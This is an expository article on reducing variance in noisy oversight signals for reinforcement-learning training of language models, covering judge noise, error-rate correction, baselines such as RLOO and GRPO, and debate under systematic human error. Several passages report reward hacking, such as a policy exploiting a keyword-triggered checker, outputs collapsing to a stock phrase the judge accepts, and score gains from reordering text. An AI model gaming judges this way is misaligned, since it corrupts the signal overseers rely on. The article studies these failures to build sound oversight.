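# Reducing variance in unbiased but noisy oversight signals for training AI

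## What an unbiased but noisy oversight signal is

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a judge scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The judge may be a person or another model. The score is an oversight signal, which is any judgment of an output used as a reward or label in training. For some tasks, a program can compute the score exactly. For many others, a second judgment of the same output may well differ from the first, so a signal can be right on average even if individual judgments are often wrong. How much this matters depends on what kind of error the judge makes.

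### Three signals

In the simplest case, a developer shows a language model a solution to a mathematics problem, asks whether it is correct, and records 1 for yes and 0 for no. Language models usually sample their replies at random, so the model can answer "yes" on one call and "no" on the next for the same solution. If it accepts a solution on 70% of calls, the score from any single call is still 1 or 0 rather than 0.7.

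A debate gives a second kind of signal. Suppose a model answers that a long contract lets a tenant leave early. One copy of the model defends the answer, another attacks it, each quotes clauses, and a judge who has not read the whole contract picks a winner. The attacker may find the decisive notice period on one run and miss it on the next. The outcome therefore varies with both the arguments the debaters happen to sample and the judge's reading.

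In the third case, a careful human saves time by labeling only a random fraction of the outputs, say one in ten. To keep the average reward correct, the developer can multiply each label by ten and give the unlabeled outputs a reward of zero. An output that deserves a 1 then receives 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Its average reward is still 1, but the variance is 9, whereas the variance of a single 0-or-1 verdict can never exceed 0.25.

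An oversight signal is meant to measure some target quantity. Here r(x, y) denotes the target when the model gives output y to prompt x, and R denotes the signal that the training run receives. The signal is unbiased if, for every output, the average of R over repeated sampling equals r(x, y). Bias is the difference between that average and r(x, y). Variance is the average squared distance of R from its own mean. Averaging n independent samples of R for the same output divides the variance of their noise by n and leaves the bias unchanged.

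This definition requires the signal to be right on average for every output. A judge who scores long answers 0.2 too high and short answers 0.2 too low may be right on average over a whole dataset, but is biased about each answer in it. Asking the judge again produces the same mistake, so the error is persistent. Stored labels can also cause persistent errors. If an annotator once marked a wrong answer as right, and the training run reuses that label whenever the answer appears, the mistake is no longer fresh noise.

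Whether a signal is unbiased also depends on what it is meant to estimate. A single verdict from a model judge is, by construction, an unbiased estimate of how often that judge would accept the output, but it is usually a biased estimate of whether the output is correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, reports a model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on a set of competition mathematics problems. If those rates depend only on correctness, the judge's average verdict is 0.336 for a wrong solution and 0.838 for a correct one, where the target values are 0 and 1. The judge is lenient, and the gap between wrong and correct solutions is about half what it should be, but correct solutions still score higher on average.

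### Why fresh noise leaves the expected update unchanged

The policy is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution π(y | x) over outputs y for each prompt x. Training changes the model's parameters, the numerical weights that determine those probabilities. The aim is to raise the average target value, E(r), where E stands for the average over prompts and sampled outputs. The policy gradient is the direction in parameter space in which this average rises fastest:

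∇E(r) = E( r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) )

The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to change the parameters in to make output y more likely. The estimator samples some outputs, multiplies the direction for each output by that output's reward, and averages the results. It is called REINFORCE, and most current methods descend from it.

Now replace the true reward r by an unbiased signal R with fresh noise. Average first over repeated verdicts on a fixed output, then over outputs:

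E( R · ∇ log π ) = E( E(R | x, y) · ∇ log π ) = E( r · ∇ log π )

The first step holds because ∇ log π is constant once the output is fixed. The second follows from the definition of an unbiased signal. *Unbiased Weight Maximization* (2023) contains this argument for a single artificial neuron that is either on or off. The proof requires only that the signal be unbiased at each output, so it covers 0-or-1 verdicts, whose noise is largest where the judge is most undecided. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a version for sequences of actions under the stricter assumption that the noise has the same distribution everywhere. They also show that the noise adds at most a variance term inversely proportional to the number of sampled trajectories.

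A toy case shows how much noisy verdicts can increase the variance of a gradient estimate. Suppose a policy chooses between outputs A and B with equal probability, their true rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, and a single parameter raises the probability of A. The "make this more likely" term is then +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. With the true rewards, each sample contributes +0.3 or −0.2, which gives a mean of 0.05 and a variance of 0.0625. Now suppose a judge instead gives 0-or-1 verdicts, accepting each output with probability equal to its true reward. A sample contributes +0.5 if A is sampled and accepted (probability 0.3), −0.5 if B is sampled and accepted (probability 0.2), and 0 otherwise. The mean is still 0.05, but the variance nearly doubles to 0.1225. Reducing the standard error to the size of the gradient itself takes about 25 samples with true rewards and 49 with verdicts.

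Suppose instead that the judge favours some feature of B and accepts it 70% of the time. The expected gradient becomes 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.7) = −0.025. Training now moves towards the worse output, and more samples only make that movement steadier. Timor and colleagues state the general result that the expected squared error of the gradient estimate is a variance term divided by the number of trajectories, plus the squared length of the gradient of the average bias. Averaging over more trajectories reduces only the first term. Bias distorts learning only when it differs between outputs. If a judge adds the same amount to every output's score, the average bias does not depend on the policy, so its gradient is zero and the expected update is unchanged.

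Experiments with deliberately corrupted rewards mostly support this, although the rewards they use are not strictly unbiased. Researchers usually flip verdicts at random, which makes the average reward a constant plus J times the true reward, where J is one minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. The constant drops out of the expected gradient, and a positive J shortens the gradient without changing its direction. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed an idealised training process in which any positive J leads to the same final accuracy, only more slowly, while a negative J makes the policy's answers progressively worse. In their runs on a Python coding task, training switched from improving the policy to worsening it at J = 0, as predicted.

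In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random with systematic errors on sums of decimal numbers, where they could check every answer exactly. Moderate random noise delayed learning but had little effect on final performance. To create systematic errors, they made the checker accept any output that contained a chosen keyword. When the keyword was "Certainly", the policy stalled at a mediocre level. When it was "python", the policy learned to write code-like text ending in an arbitrary number, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. This was reward hacking, since the policy earned reward from the checker's mistake while its real performance fell. A low initial error rate did not prevent it, because the policy could learn to produce the triggering outputs more often.

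The claim that noise only increases the number of samples needed is about the expected value of one update. A training run consists of thousands of updates, each starting from where the last one happened to land, and it ends when the budget runs out. Gupta and Joshi report that in the coding experiments, runs at J = 0.3 finished with scores of 14.6 to 16.0, against 20.8 with clean rewards. They also cite work in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points when the number of passes through the data was fixed and a penalty held the policy near its starting point, although part of that loss may come from the training setup. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped, which the idealised theory does not predict. It therefore seems reasonable to assume that fresh noise can do substantial harm, and in some setups enough to determine the outcome of a run.

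### When the signal passes through a nonlinear function

The proof works because the reward R enters the gradient only as a multiplier. If the training algorithm first applies a nonlinear function f to the reward, the guarantee generally fails, because the average of f(R) can differ from f of the average of R. For example, if a judge accepts an output with probability 0.7, its average verdict is 0.7, and the square of that average is 0.49. But squaring a 0-or-1 verdict doesn't change it, so the squared verdicts still average 0.7.

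Selection also introduces bias, though less obviously. Suppose two outputs each have an acceptance probability of 0.5, each is judged once, and the higher verdict becomes the score of the selected output. That score averages 0.75 instead of 0.5, because at least one of the two verdicts is a 1 three times out of four. Scoring the selected output with a new verdict removes the bias. For the square, the product of two independent verdicts has the right average, 0.49. Averaging many verdicts before applying the function also helps when the function is smooth, because the remaining bias shrinks roughly in proportion to the variance of the average.

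Common training algorithms contain such functions. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which is computed from the same noisy verdicts as the rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives a correction for known error rates. In a GRPO variant that skips the division, the correction recovers the gradient of the clean objective exactly. With the division, it recovers the gradient only up to a multiplying factor, which approaches one as the estimate of the standard deviation improves.

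### Where the question comes from

Much of this view of oversight goes back to essays that Paul Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, wrote in the mid-2010s about training AI systems on human judgments too expensive to collect for every decision. One of them, Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, starts from the common problem that training data can contain spurious correlations that do not hold in use. Ideally the training data would be a random subset of the cases the system meets in deployment, and the system would keep learning from them. Since people cannot label everything, they label a small random fraction. Christiano argued that if the system cannot predict which decisions a human will check, the checked decisions cannot differ noticeably from the rest. In one version, each decision has a 0.001% chance of being sent to a human, and the system otherwise acts on its prediction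 of what the human would have said.

Christiano also saw that noise in absolute scores can hide a small difference between two actions. Suppose we estimate how happy Alice will be in a year if she drinks a cup of coffee and how happy she will be if she does not, then subtract. Both estimates carry a year's worth of uncertainty, which is much larger than the effect of the coffee. Asking the overseer directly which action is better, and by how much, may avoid this if the noise in a comparison depends on how far apart the actions are. That assumption about human judgment needs checking. Comparisons can also add noise, because often only one of the two actions can be carried out and the overseer has to guess what the other would have led to.

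Rewards of very different sizes also add variance. Christiano proposed oversampling high-stakes decisions during training and scaling their rewards down by the same factor. Suppose one decision in a thousand carries a reward of 1,000. It contributes 1 to the average reward and 1,000 to the average squared reward. If such decisions appear a hundred times as often in training, with rewards of 10, they still contribute 1 to the average reward but only 10 to the average squared reward. Christiano was less hopeful about decisions that are both extremely rare and extremely important, where a system has few examples to learn from however they are weighted.

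The last of these ideas concerns the outputs that nobody checks. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) calls this setting semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes but is judged on its performance in all of them. The agent can ignore the unlabelled episodes, but learning is then generally very slow. The paper suggests testing whether an agent that sees its reward on a random 10% of episodes could learn nearly as fast as one that always sees it. A cleaning robot, for instance, might learn that visible dirt predicts a detailed human evaluation, and when that prediction fails. A learned predictor like this gives a steadier signal but can introduce bias, and a handful of detailed evaluations may not contain enough information to correct it.

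Christiano considered all of these the relatively straightforward part of designing rewards. He thought the harder part included dealing with agents capable enough to find actions that exploit flaws in the overseer's judgment. Reducing variance does little to solve that problem.

### The running example

In a hypothetical training run, a model judge gives each output one verdict, 0 or 1, and accepts half of the outputs. The target is the judge's own probability of accepting the output, so the signal is unbiased by definition. A 0-or-1 variable with mean m has variance m(1 − m), so the verdicts have a variance of 0.25, which comes from three sources.

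| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between prompts | 0.06 | 24% |
| Differences between outputs to the same prompt | 0.03 | 12% |
| Verdict noise | 0.16 | 64% |
| Total | 0.25 | 100% |

The split follows from the law of total variance: the variance of any quantity equals the variance of its group averages plus the average variance inside the groups. Grouping the verdicts by prompt separates the 0.06 from everything that happens within a prompt. Grouping again by output, within each prompt, separates the 0.03 from the variation among repeated verdicts on one output. In symbols, with p(x, y) for the probability that the judge accepts output y:

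Var(R) = Var( E(p | x) ) + E( Var(p | x) ) + E( p(1 − p) )

In one population that fits these numbers, every output is either good or poor. The judge accepts a good output 80% of the time and a poor one 20% of the time, so the verdict noise is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both. Half the prompts are easy, and about 91% of the outputs to them are good. The other half are hard, and only about 9% of the outputs to them are good. The judge therefore accepts about 74% of outputs on easy prompts and 26% on hard ones, which produces the 0.06.

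The policy does not control which prompts it receives, so it can improve only by shifting towards the better outputs for each prompt. Differences between outputs for the same prompt account for 0.03 of the variance, less than a fifth of the verdict noise. Collecting more verdicts per output or generating more outputs would reduce that noise, but a judge call takes a fifth of the compute needed to generate an output. If generating an output takes one unit of compute, an output with one verdict takes 1.2 units and an output with six verdicts takes 2.2.

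None of these figures measures whether the judge is right. If the judge reliably favours longer answers, that preference raises the acceptance probability of long outputs on every call, so it is included in the 0.03 and can't be distinguished there from a difference in quality.

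## Measuring the noise and testing for bias

Before paying for variance reduction, a developer needs a rough idea of how much of the judge's error is verdict noise and how much is persistent error or bias. Three measurements on a few hundred of the policy's own outputs can provide it:

1. Give the judge exactly the same input several times. The variation among its verdicts is the verdict noise.
2. Reword each output without changing its meaning, and have the judge score every version. Variation beyond the verdict noise is persistent error, since the quality of the output has not changed.
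3. Obtain trusted labels for a random sample of the outputs, for example from careful expert review, and compare the judge's average verdict with them. The gap is the bias.

### Repeating the same input

For 0-or-1 verdicts, two calls per output are enough to measure the noise. If the judge accepts an output with probability p, two independent verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the verdict noise. In the running example the verdict noise is 0.16, so the two verdicts would disagree on 32% of outputs. With 500 outputs, that estimate would have a standard error of about two percentage points.

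The same calls also show how much the judge's verdicts differ between outputs once noise is removed. In the running example, the average of two verdicts has a variance of 0.17. Averaging halves the verdict noise to 0.08, and subtracting that leaves 0.09 for differences between prompts and between outputs.

Published figures depend heavily on temperature, which controls how randomly a language model samples its reply. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining changes probably come from small numerical differences between runs on the provider's servers. Open-ended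 conversation seems harder to judge consistently. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and found 0.265 for Llama 3.1 and 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1 on a benchmark of multi-turn chats.

Lowering the temperature makes a judge's verdicts less noisy but also hides differences between outputs. Suppose a judge accepts one output 55% of the time and another 95% of the time. At temperature 0 it will, roughly speaking, accept both on every call.

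Repeat noise may also be a small part of the problem. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve model judges score 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Variation among repeats made up 7.8% of the total variance. Differences in severity, where some judges marked every essay lower than others did, made up 16.7%. Another 14.3% came from judges disagreeing about particular essays consistently across repeats.

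In a training run with a single judge, uniform severity drops out of the expected update, but persistent disagreement about particular essays remains. This disagreement had a variance of 3,471 squared points, against 1,877 for repeat noise, so even unlimited repeats would remove only about 35% of the two combined. That percentage may well be too high, because comparing the judges only with one another can't reveal any error that all twelve share.

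### Rewording the output

In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a judge's score depends on wording, using travel plans for groups with conflicting wishes. They adapted each of five real requests to groups of two, three, five and eight travellers, and prepared a good, a medium and a poor plan for every group, which gave 60 seed responses.

They then made 55 versions of each seed, five for each of eleven types of change. The changes included reordering the sections about individual travellers, turning prose into bullet points, paraphrasing the text, and moving the evidence about a badly served traveller. Simple rules produced many of the versions. A language model wrote the rest from a structured record of the plan's facts, to keep the content the same. Three judges, Qwen3.5-Plus, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored every version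 from 1 to 10 at temperature 0. They also scored each unchanged seed five times.

For the medium and good plans, the variances pooled over the three judges were as follows:

| Travellers | Exact repeats | Reworded versions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 1.28 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 1.10 | 0.68 |

Each judge scored a reworded version only once, so those scores also contain verdict noise. The difference is a rough estimate of the wording's own contribution. For groups of eight, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.8 points on the ten-point scale.

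Reordering the sections about each traveller produced a variance of 0.85 for groups of eight across all quality levels, almost the same as the 0.86 for all the changes together. A rule did the reordering mechanically, so the variance probably doesn't come from the rewriting model changing the plans themselves.

The Gemini judge returned the same score on every exact repeat, so its measured verdict noise was zero. But its variance across rewordings reached 1.72, and reordering the sections moved one plan's score from 3.5 to 5.5. The DeepSeek judge was noisy even at temperature 0. On medium plans for eight travellers, its variance was 1.31 across repeats and 1.32 across rewordings, so there was no sign that wording had an effect beyond the noise.

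Gemini's result shows that a judge that never varies on repeats can still be unreliable, because all of its error is persistent. A policy trained on such a judge could gain two points by mentioning the travellers in a different order, and reinforcement learning tends to find such changes. Scoring a randomly chosen rewording of each output would turn some of this persistent error into fresh noise, which averaging can reduce, although someone has to pay for the rewordings and check that they preserve the meaning.

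Even then the average may be wrong, because averaging many calls converges on the judge's own way of weighing one traveller against another, which may not be the one the developer intended, as Zheng and colleagues point out. Their training experiment also suggests that a more stable score does not always train a better policy. With Gemini as the judge and groups of eight, scoring against a fixed rubric instead of giving an overall score cut the variance across rewordings from 1.57 to 0.82. Yet a policy trained on rubric scores reached a group utility of 6.31, against 6.50 for one trained on overall scores. Their method, which fixes each traveller's weight before the judge sees any plan, had a variance of 0.75, and a policy trained with it reached a group utility of 7.07.

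### Correcting for known error rates

Rewording cannot reveal an error that the judge makes on every version of an output. For that the developer needs trusted labels. With 0-or-1 verdicts, the comparison comes down to the false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of wrong outputs the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate (FNR), which is the share of correct outputs it rejects. If these rates are known, a simple formula turns a verdict V into an unbiased estimate of correctness:

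corrected verdict = (V − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

With a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.1, an acceptance becomes 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and a rejection becomes −0.2/0.7, or about −0.29. A correct output then averages 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0. Dividing by 0.7 multiplies the variance by 1/0.49, or about 2. For the lenient mathematics judge described earlier, the variance would almost quadruple.

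If the two rates add up to more than one, the denominator is negative and the formula reverses the judge's verdict. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) proves that, under idealised assumptions, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70%. To use the first judge, the developer needs enough labels to learn that it is reliably wrong.

The correction changes only the length of the average update for a single judge with one pair of error rates that add up to less than one. *Noise-corrected GRPO* uses one such pair, estimated on a small calibration set.

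The correction is more useful when error rates differ between groups of outputs. Suppose a judge accepts 40% of long wrong answers but only 10% of short ones. Training on the raw verdicts would reward the policy for making its wrong answers longer. Correcting each group with its own error rates brings the average score for wrong answers to zero in both groups, which removes that incentive, but it requires enough labels in each group to estimate those rates.

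### When a corrected judge beats human labels alone

If people have to label some outputs anyway, a developer could skip the judge and use the human labels directly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) work out which option better estimates a model's overall accuracy in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They apply the formula above to the judge's acceptance rate. If a judge with error rates of 0.2 and 0.1 accepts 50% of outputs, the estimated accuracy is (0.5 − 0.2)/0.7, or about 43%.

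This estimate is uncertain because the test set is finite and because the error rates are themselves estimates. Let θ be the true accuracy, a the judge's acceptance rate, n the number of test outputs, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of wrong and correct outputs with human labels. The variance is approximately:

[ a(1 − a)/n + (1 − θ)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ² · FNR(1 − FNR)/m₁ ] / (1 − FPR − FNR)²

Judge calls are cheap, so n can be very large and the first term almost vanishes. The remaining terms depend on the human labels.

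Lee and colleagues compare this with using all m human labels to estimate the true accuracy θ directly, which has variance θ(1 − θ)/m. If the judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong outputs, the corrected estimate can have lower variance than the direct one only when the judge's accuracy exceeds about 85%. Just above this threshold, its variance is lower only when about half the outputs are correct. With a 90% accurate judge, its variance is lower whenever θ is between about 17% and 83%, and 44% lower when θ is 50%.

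None of the seven judges tested met the condition on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest, so newer models may well meet it. GPT-4.1-mini already met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

The correction can also make rankings less accurate when labels are scarce. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by their Chatbot Arena win rates, using 10% of the human-labelled comparisons to estimate the judge's error rates. Raw verdicts from GPT-4.1 recovered the exact human ranking in 86% of random splits, but corrected verdicts did so in only 46%. With 40% of the comparisons available for calibration, the correction raised the figure from 61% to 75%. For Gemini-3-Flash, whose raw verdicts never recovered the ranking, correction raised the figure to 37% even with only 10% of the comparisons.

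These results concern the average accuracy of a fixed model. Training needs a reward for each output, which human labels on a small sample cannot directly supply. The 85% threshold is therefore much more useful for measuring progress during training than for choosing a reward.

### Error rates that change during training

The share of correct outputs should change as the policy improves, and the estimator stays unbiased when it does. But the estimator assumes that the judge's error rates on correct and on wrong outputs stay the same, and training can easily change them.

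Gupta and Joshi cite a checker, working without reference answers, that rejected 68% of wrong solutions from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones, so its false-positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Suppose a developer had measured a false-positive rate of 0.32 and a false-negative rate of 0.1 with the weaker models, and kept using both to correct rewards for the stronger ones. A wrong solution would then receive an average corrected reward of (0.83 − 0.32)/0.58, or about 0.88, instead of 0. The checker's error rates were also averages over problems that varied widely. It rejected 49% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

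That comparison used different generators rather than one policy during training. For judges that have a reference answer, Gupta and Joshi treat the drift as a hypothesis. However, training on rubrics provides some direct evidence. With a weak judge of medical answers, the share of newly credited rubric items that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% during training. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

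A random sample of early outputs can also miss an error. Some judges accept a response that consists of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. An untrained policy rarely produces such responses, so they barely affect the measured false-positive rate. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of outputs eventually became "Thought Process:". They recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and testing the judge separately with adversarial inputs. Repeating the measurement during a long run seems sensible.

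The judge can also change if a company hosts it and updates the model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges and found that average scores shifted in every pair, by as much as 133 points out of 1,000. Rescoring the same 20 essays after each update would usually have detected four of the shifts, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays.

### Slips and systematic errors in human judges

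All of this assumes that the trusted labels are right. Human labels are noisy too, and a second rater can help measure that noise. On four sets of English-language student essays, Sunkavalli found correlations of 0.62 to 0.77 between two trained raters. If the raters' errors are independent and equally large, between 23% and 38% of the variance in one rater's scores is error. Averaging the scores of more raters would reduce this error, but it would not remove a mistake that most people make.

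*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) considers what such errors mean for debate. In the theory of debate, a long evaluation breaks a hard question into many small ones and puts some of them to a human. If the human's errors are random, the evaluation can repeat the question. If the human is systematically wrong about a question, the evaluation has to reach its conclusion through different ones.

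Irving, of the UK AI Security Institute, proposes assuming that humans are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, without assuming anyone knows which. One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and her opponent, Bob, may overwrite the human's answers on any set of questions that makes up no more than ε of the total. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of errors. Since nobody could write the whole set down, Irving suggests having a frozen copy of Bob decide, question by question, whether to reject the human's answer. Random sampling would check that the copy rejects no more than ε of the answers.

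The problem is the phrase "all questions". Humans may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters might take half of their questions from that 1%, and half the answers would then be wrong. A false-positive rate measured before training can become inaccurate for the same reason. Developers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but they still have to assume that humans answer nearly all of them correctly.

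In a reply, the researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could determine ε for questions without known answers. Dai also doubted that many arguments would survive. For example, if the debate is about whether a particular computer program halts, the relevant questions may be a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so Bob could overwrite every answer that matters. Irving answered that larger teams of experts with more time could sometimes provide better answers to compare against. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it slightly, though Irving did not much like this option. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, argued for a more detailed model of human error, because tiredness and haste produce mostly random mistakes, while manipulation produces mistakes in a predictable direction.

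Experiments on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, suggest that errors of the second sort can arise without any manipulation. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people to answer two-choice questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban after chatting with GPT-3.5. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers. Separately, half knew that they could earn a bonus. The model alone was right 75% of the time and the participants 71%. Neither the arguments nor the bonus significantly improved overall accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, however, people who had read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong.

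*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, gave people much more time in its main experiment. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks. They stated an initial probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time"; its accuracy was 75%. Half of them also received the model's suggestions for checking its own answer. The study had a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about four questions out of 48.

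The suggestions did not help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others (p = 0.19), and the other two planned comparisons were not significant either. Among the first 67 participants, those with suggestions did slightly worse on all three measures, but this did not recur in the second batch. With or without suggestions, participants did no better than if they had accepted every answer from the model.

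On average, participants became more confident in the model's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. If most people respond this way, asking more of them will produce a more stable majority for the wrong answer.

It is unclear how far this generalises. The participants were not experts, the models were old, and the team did not test multi-round debates. Everyone also saw the model's answer before doing any research, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing it from the difficulty of finding good evidence. Still, it seems prudent to collect trusted labels from people who have not seen the judge's verdict. If labellers tend to agree with a verdict they are shown, the judge's measured error rates will be too low.

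## Subtracting baselines and comparing outputs

The training algorithm can reduce variance without extra judgments by subtracting a baseline from each reward, and the developer can do so by having the judge score competing outputs under the same conditions. These methods remove variation shared by the outputs to a prompt, but they leave most verdict noise in place. One popular refinement, GRPO's division by the standard deviation, can amplify that noise.

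### Why a baseline adds no bias

A baseline b is a number that the algorithm subtracts from the reward and that does not depend on the output being scored. For a fixed prompt, its average effect on the policy gradient is zero:

E( b · ∇ log π(y | x) ) = b · Σ π(y | x) · ∇π(y | x) / π(y | x) = b · ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b · ∇1 = 0

The first step is to write the average as a sum over outputs and apply the rule that the gradient of a quantity's logarithm is the quantity's gradient divided by the quantity. The probabilities of all outputs add up to one whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

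A baseline can still change the variance a great deal. In the earlier toy case, a policy chose equally often between output A, which the judge accepts 60% of the time, and output B, which it accepts 40% of the time. With a baseline of 0.5, each sample contributes +0.25 or −0.25 to the gradient estimate, and the positive value comes up 60% of the time. The mean is still 0.05, but the variance falls from 0.1225 to 0.06, which reduces the number of samples needed from 49 to about 24. The remaining variance comes entirely from noise in the judge's verdicts, because if the rewards were the true values of 0.6 and 0.4, both outputs would contribute exactly 0.05 with the same baseline.

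The running example behaves similarly. If the direction term ∇ log π is about equally long for every output, the noise in the update is roughly proportional to the average squared advantage. Without a baseline, that average is 0.5, because the judge accepts half of the outputs. Subtracting the overall acceptance rate lowers it to 0.25. A perfect prompt baseline, which equals the judge's exact acceptance rate for each prompt, also removes the 0.06 that comes from differences between prompts. That leaves 0.19, of which 0.16 is verdict noise. No baseline can remove the verdict noise, because a baseline does not depend on the verdict and so cannot cancel its randomness.

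### Using the other outputs as the baseline

In practice, the developer has to estimate the acceptance rate for each prompt. The leave-one-out method, RLOO, samples several outputs per prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each output. Because the outputs are sampled independently, the baseline does not depend on the output being scored, and the proof above still applies.

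With G outputs per prompt, the baseline is itself noisy because it averages G − 1 noisy verdicts. This raises the 0.19 in the running example to 0.19 × G/(G − 1), which is 0.22 for groups of eight. For groups of four it is 0.25, no better than subtracting one constant from every reward, and for pairs it is 0.38. Small groups help more when prompts vary more in difficulty than they do here.

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) compared RLOO with other algorithms for training on human preferences. On a summarisation task, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summary to a reference summary 77.9% of the time after training with RLOO using four outputs per prompt, 70.7% with REINFORCE using a running average as the baseline, and 67.6% with PPO, a widely used algorithm that relies on a learned critic. Part of RLOO's lead over REINFORCE may come from having more data, because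 it sampled more outputs per prompt.

They also added random noise to the reward model's scores. RLOO lost much less reward than RAFT, which trains only on the highest-scoring output in each group. This fits the earlier discussion of selection, because the top output is often the one whose score the noise raised most, and RAFT discards the others.

GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group, which includes the output's own reward. This looks like a violation of the rule, but it only shrinks the update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a two-line proof. If bᵢ is the average reward of the other outputs, the group mean is (Rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ)/G, and therefore

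Rᵢ − group mean = (G − 1)/G · (Rᵢ − bᵢ)

With eight outputs, every advantage is 7/8 of its leave-one-out value. A slightly higher learning rate makes up for the difference.

The argument for leave-one-out fails if the other outputs' rewards depend on the output being scored. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) notes this for a reward based on similarities within the group. The same problem arises if a judge compares every pair of outputs in a group and each output's reward is its share of wins. A strong output beats the others, which lowers their rewards and therefore its own leave-one-out baseline. The group mean is safer here because it is always 0.5, whatever the outputs are.

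### More elaborate baselines

A single baseline per prompt does not account for some outputs moving the parameters much further than others. Noise in the reward does more damage when the direction term is long, and this term tends to grow with the length of the response because it is a sum over tokens. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) derive a separate baseline for each token position that adjusts for these differences. Computing the exact gradient lengths would take too much computation, so they approximate them from the token probabilities the model already produces. With groups of 4, their method matched the performance of groups of 32 and used over 65% fewer tokens. In an earlier post, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with up to five rounds of tool use. Runs with other baselines collapsed after a surge in gradient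 size, while runs with theirs stayed stable.

The baseline can also depend on the output itself. Its contribution to the gradient estimate then no longer averages to zero, so the algorithm has to add back a correction term, the gradient of the baseline's average over the policy's outputs. A perfect output-dependent baseline would predict the judge's acceptance probability for each output. In the running example, it would remove the 0.03 of variance that comes from differences between outputs but leave the 0.16 that comes from the judge's noise, so the gain is small.

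Several papers had nevertheless reported large gains from action-dependent baselines in simulated robot control. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the sources of variance on two of these tasks and found that learned action-dependent baselines reduced variance no more than ordinary ones. They also checked the published code and found that one method, Q-Prop, rescaled the main term of the gradient but not the correction term, which introduced bias. When they rescaled both, Q-Prop's advantage over a standard algorithm disappeared. In another case, the reported variance reduction of up to six orders of magnitude came from comparing against a poorly trained value function with no separate baseline, and adding an ordinary baseline gave a comparable reduction. Some code also fitted the baseline to a batch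 of data and then used it on the same batch, which also introduces bias.

The biased versions sometimes trained better policies, so the bias was not always harmful. But the experiments could not support the original papers' explanation for these improvements. Improving the ordinary baseline by giving the value function the time left in an episode as an input helped more than making the baseline depend on the action.

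### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

After subtracting the mean, GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The squared advantages in a group then average one, however small the differences between the rewards were. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two outputs, the advantages depend only on which output has the higher reward.

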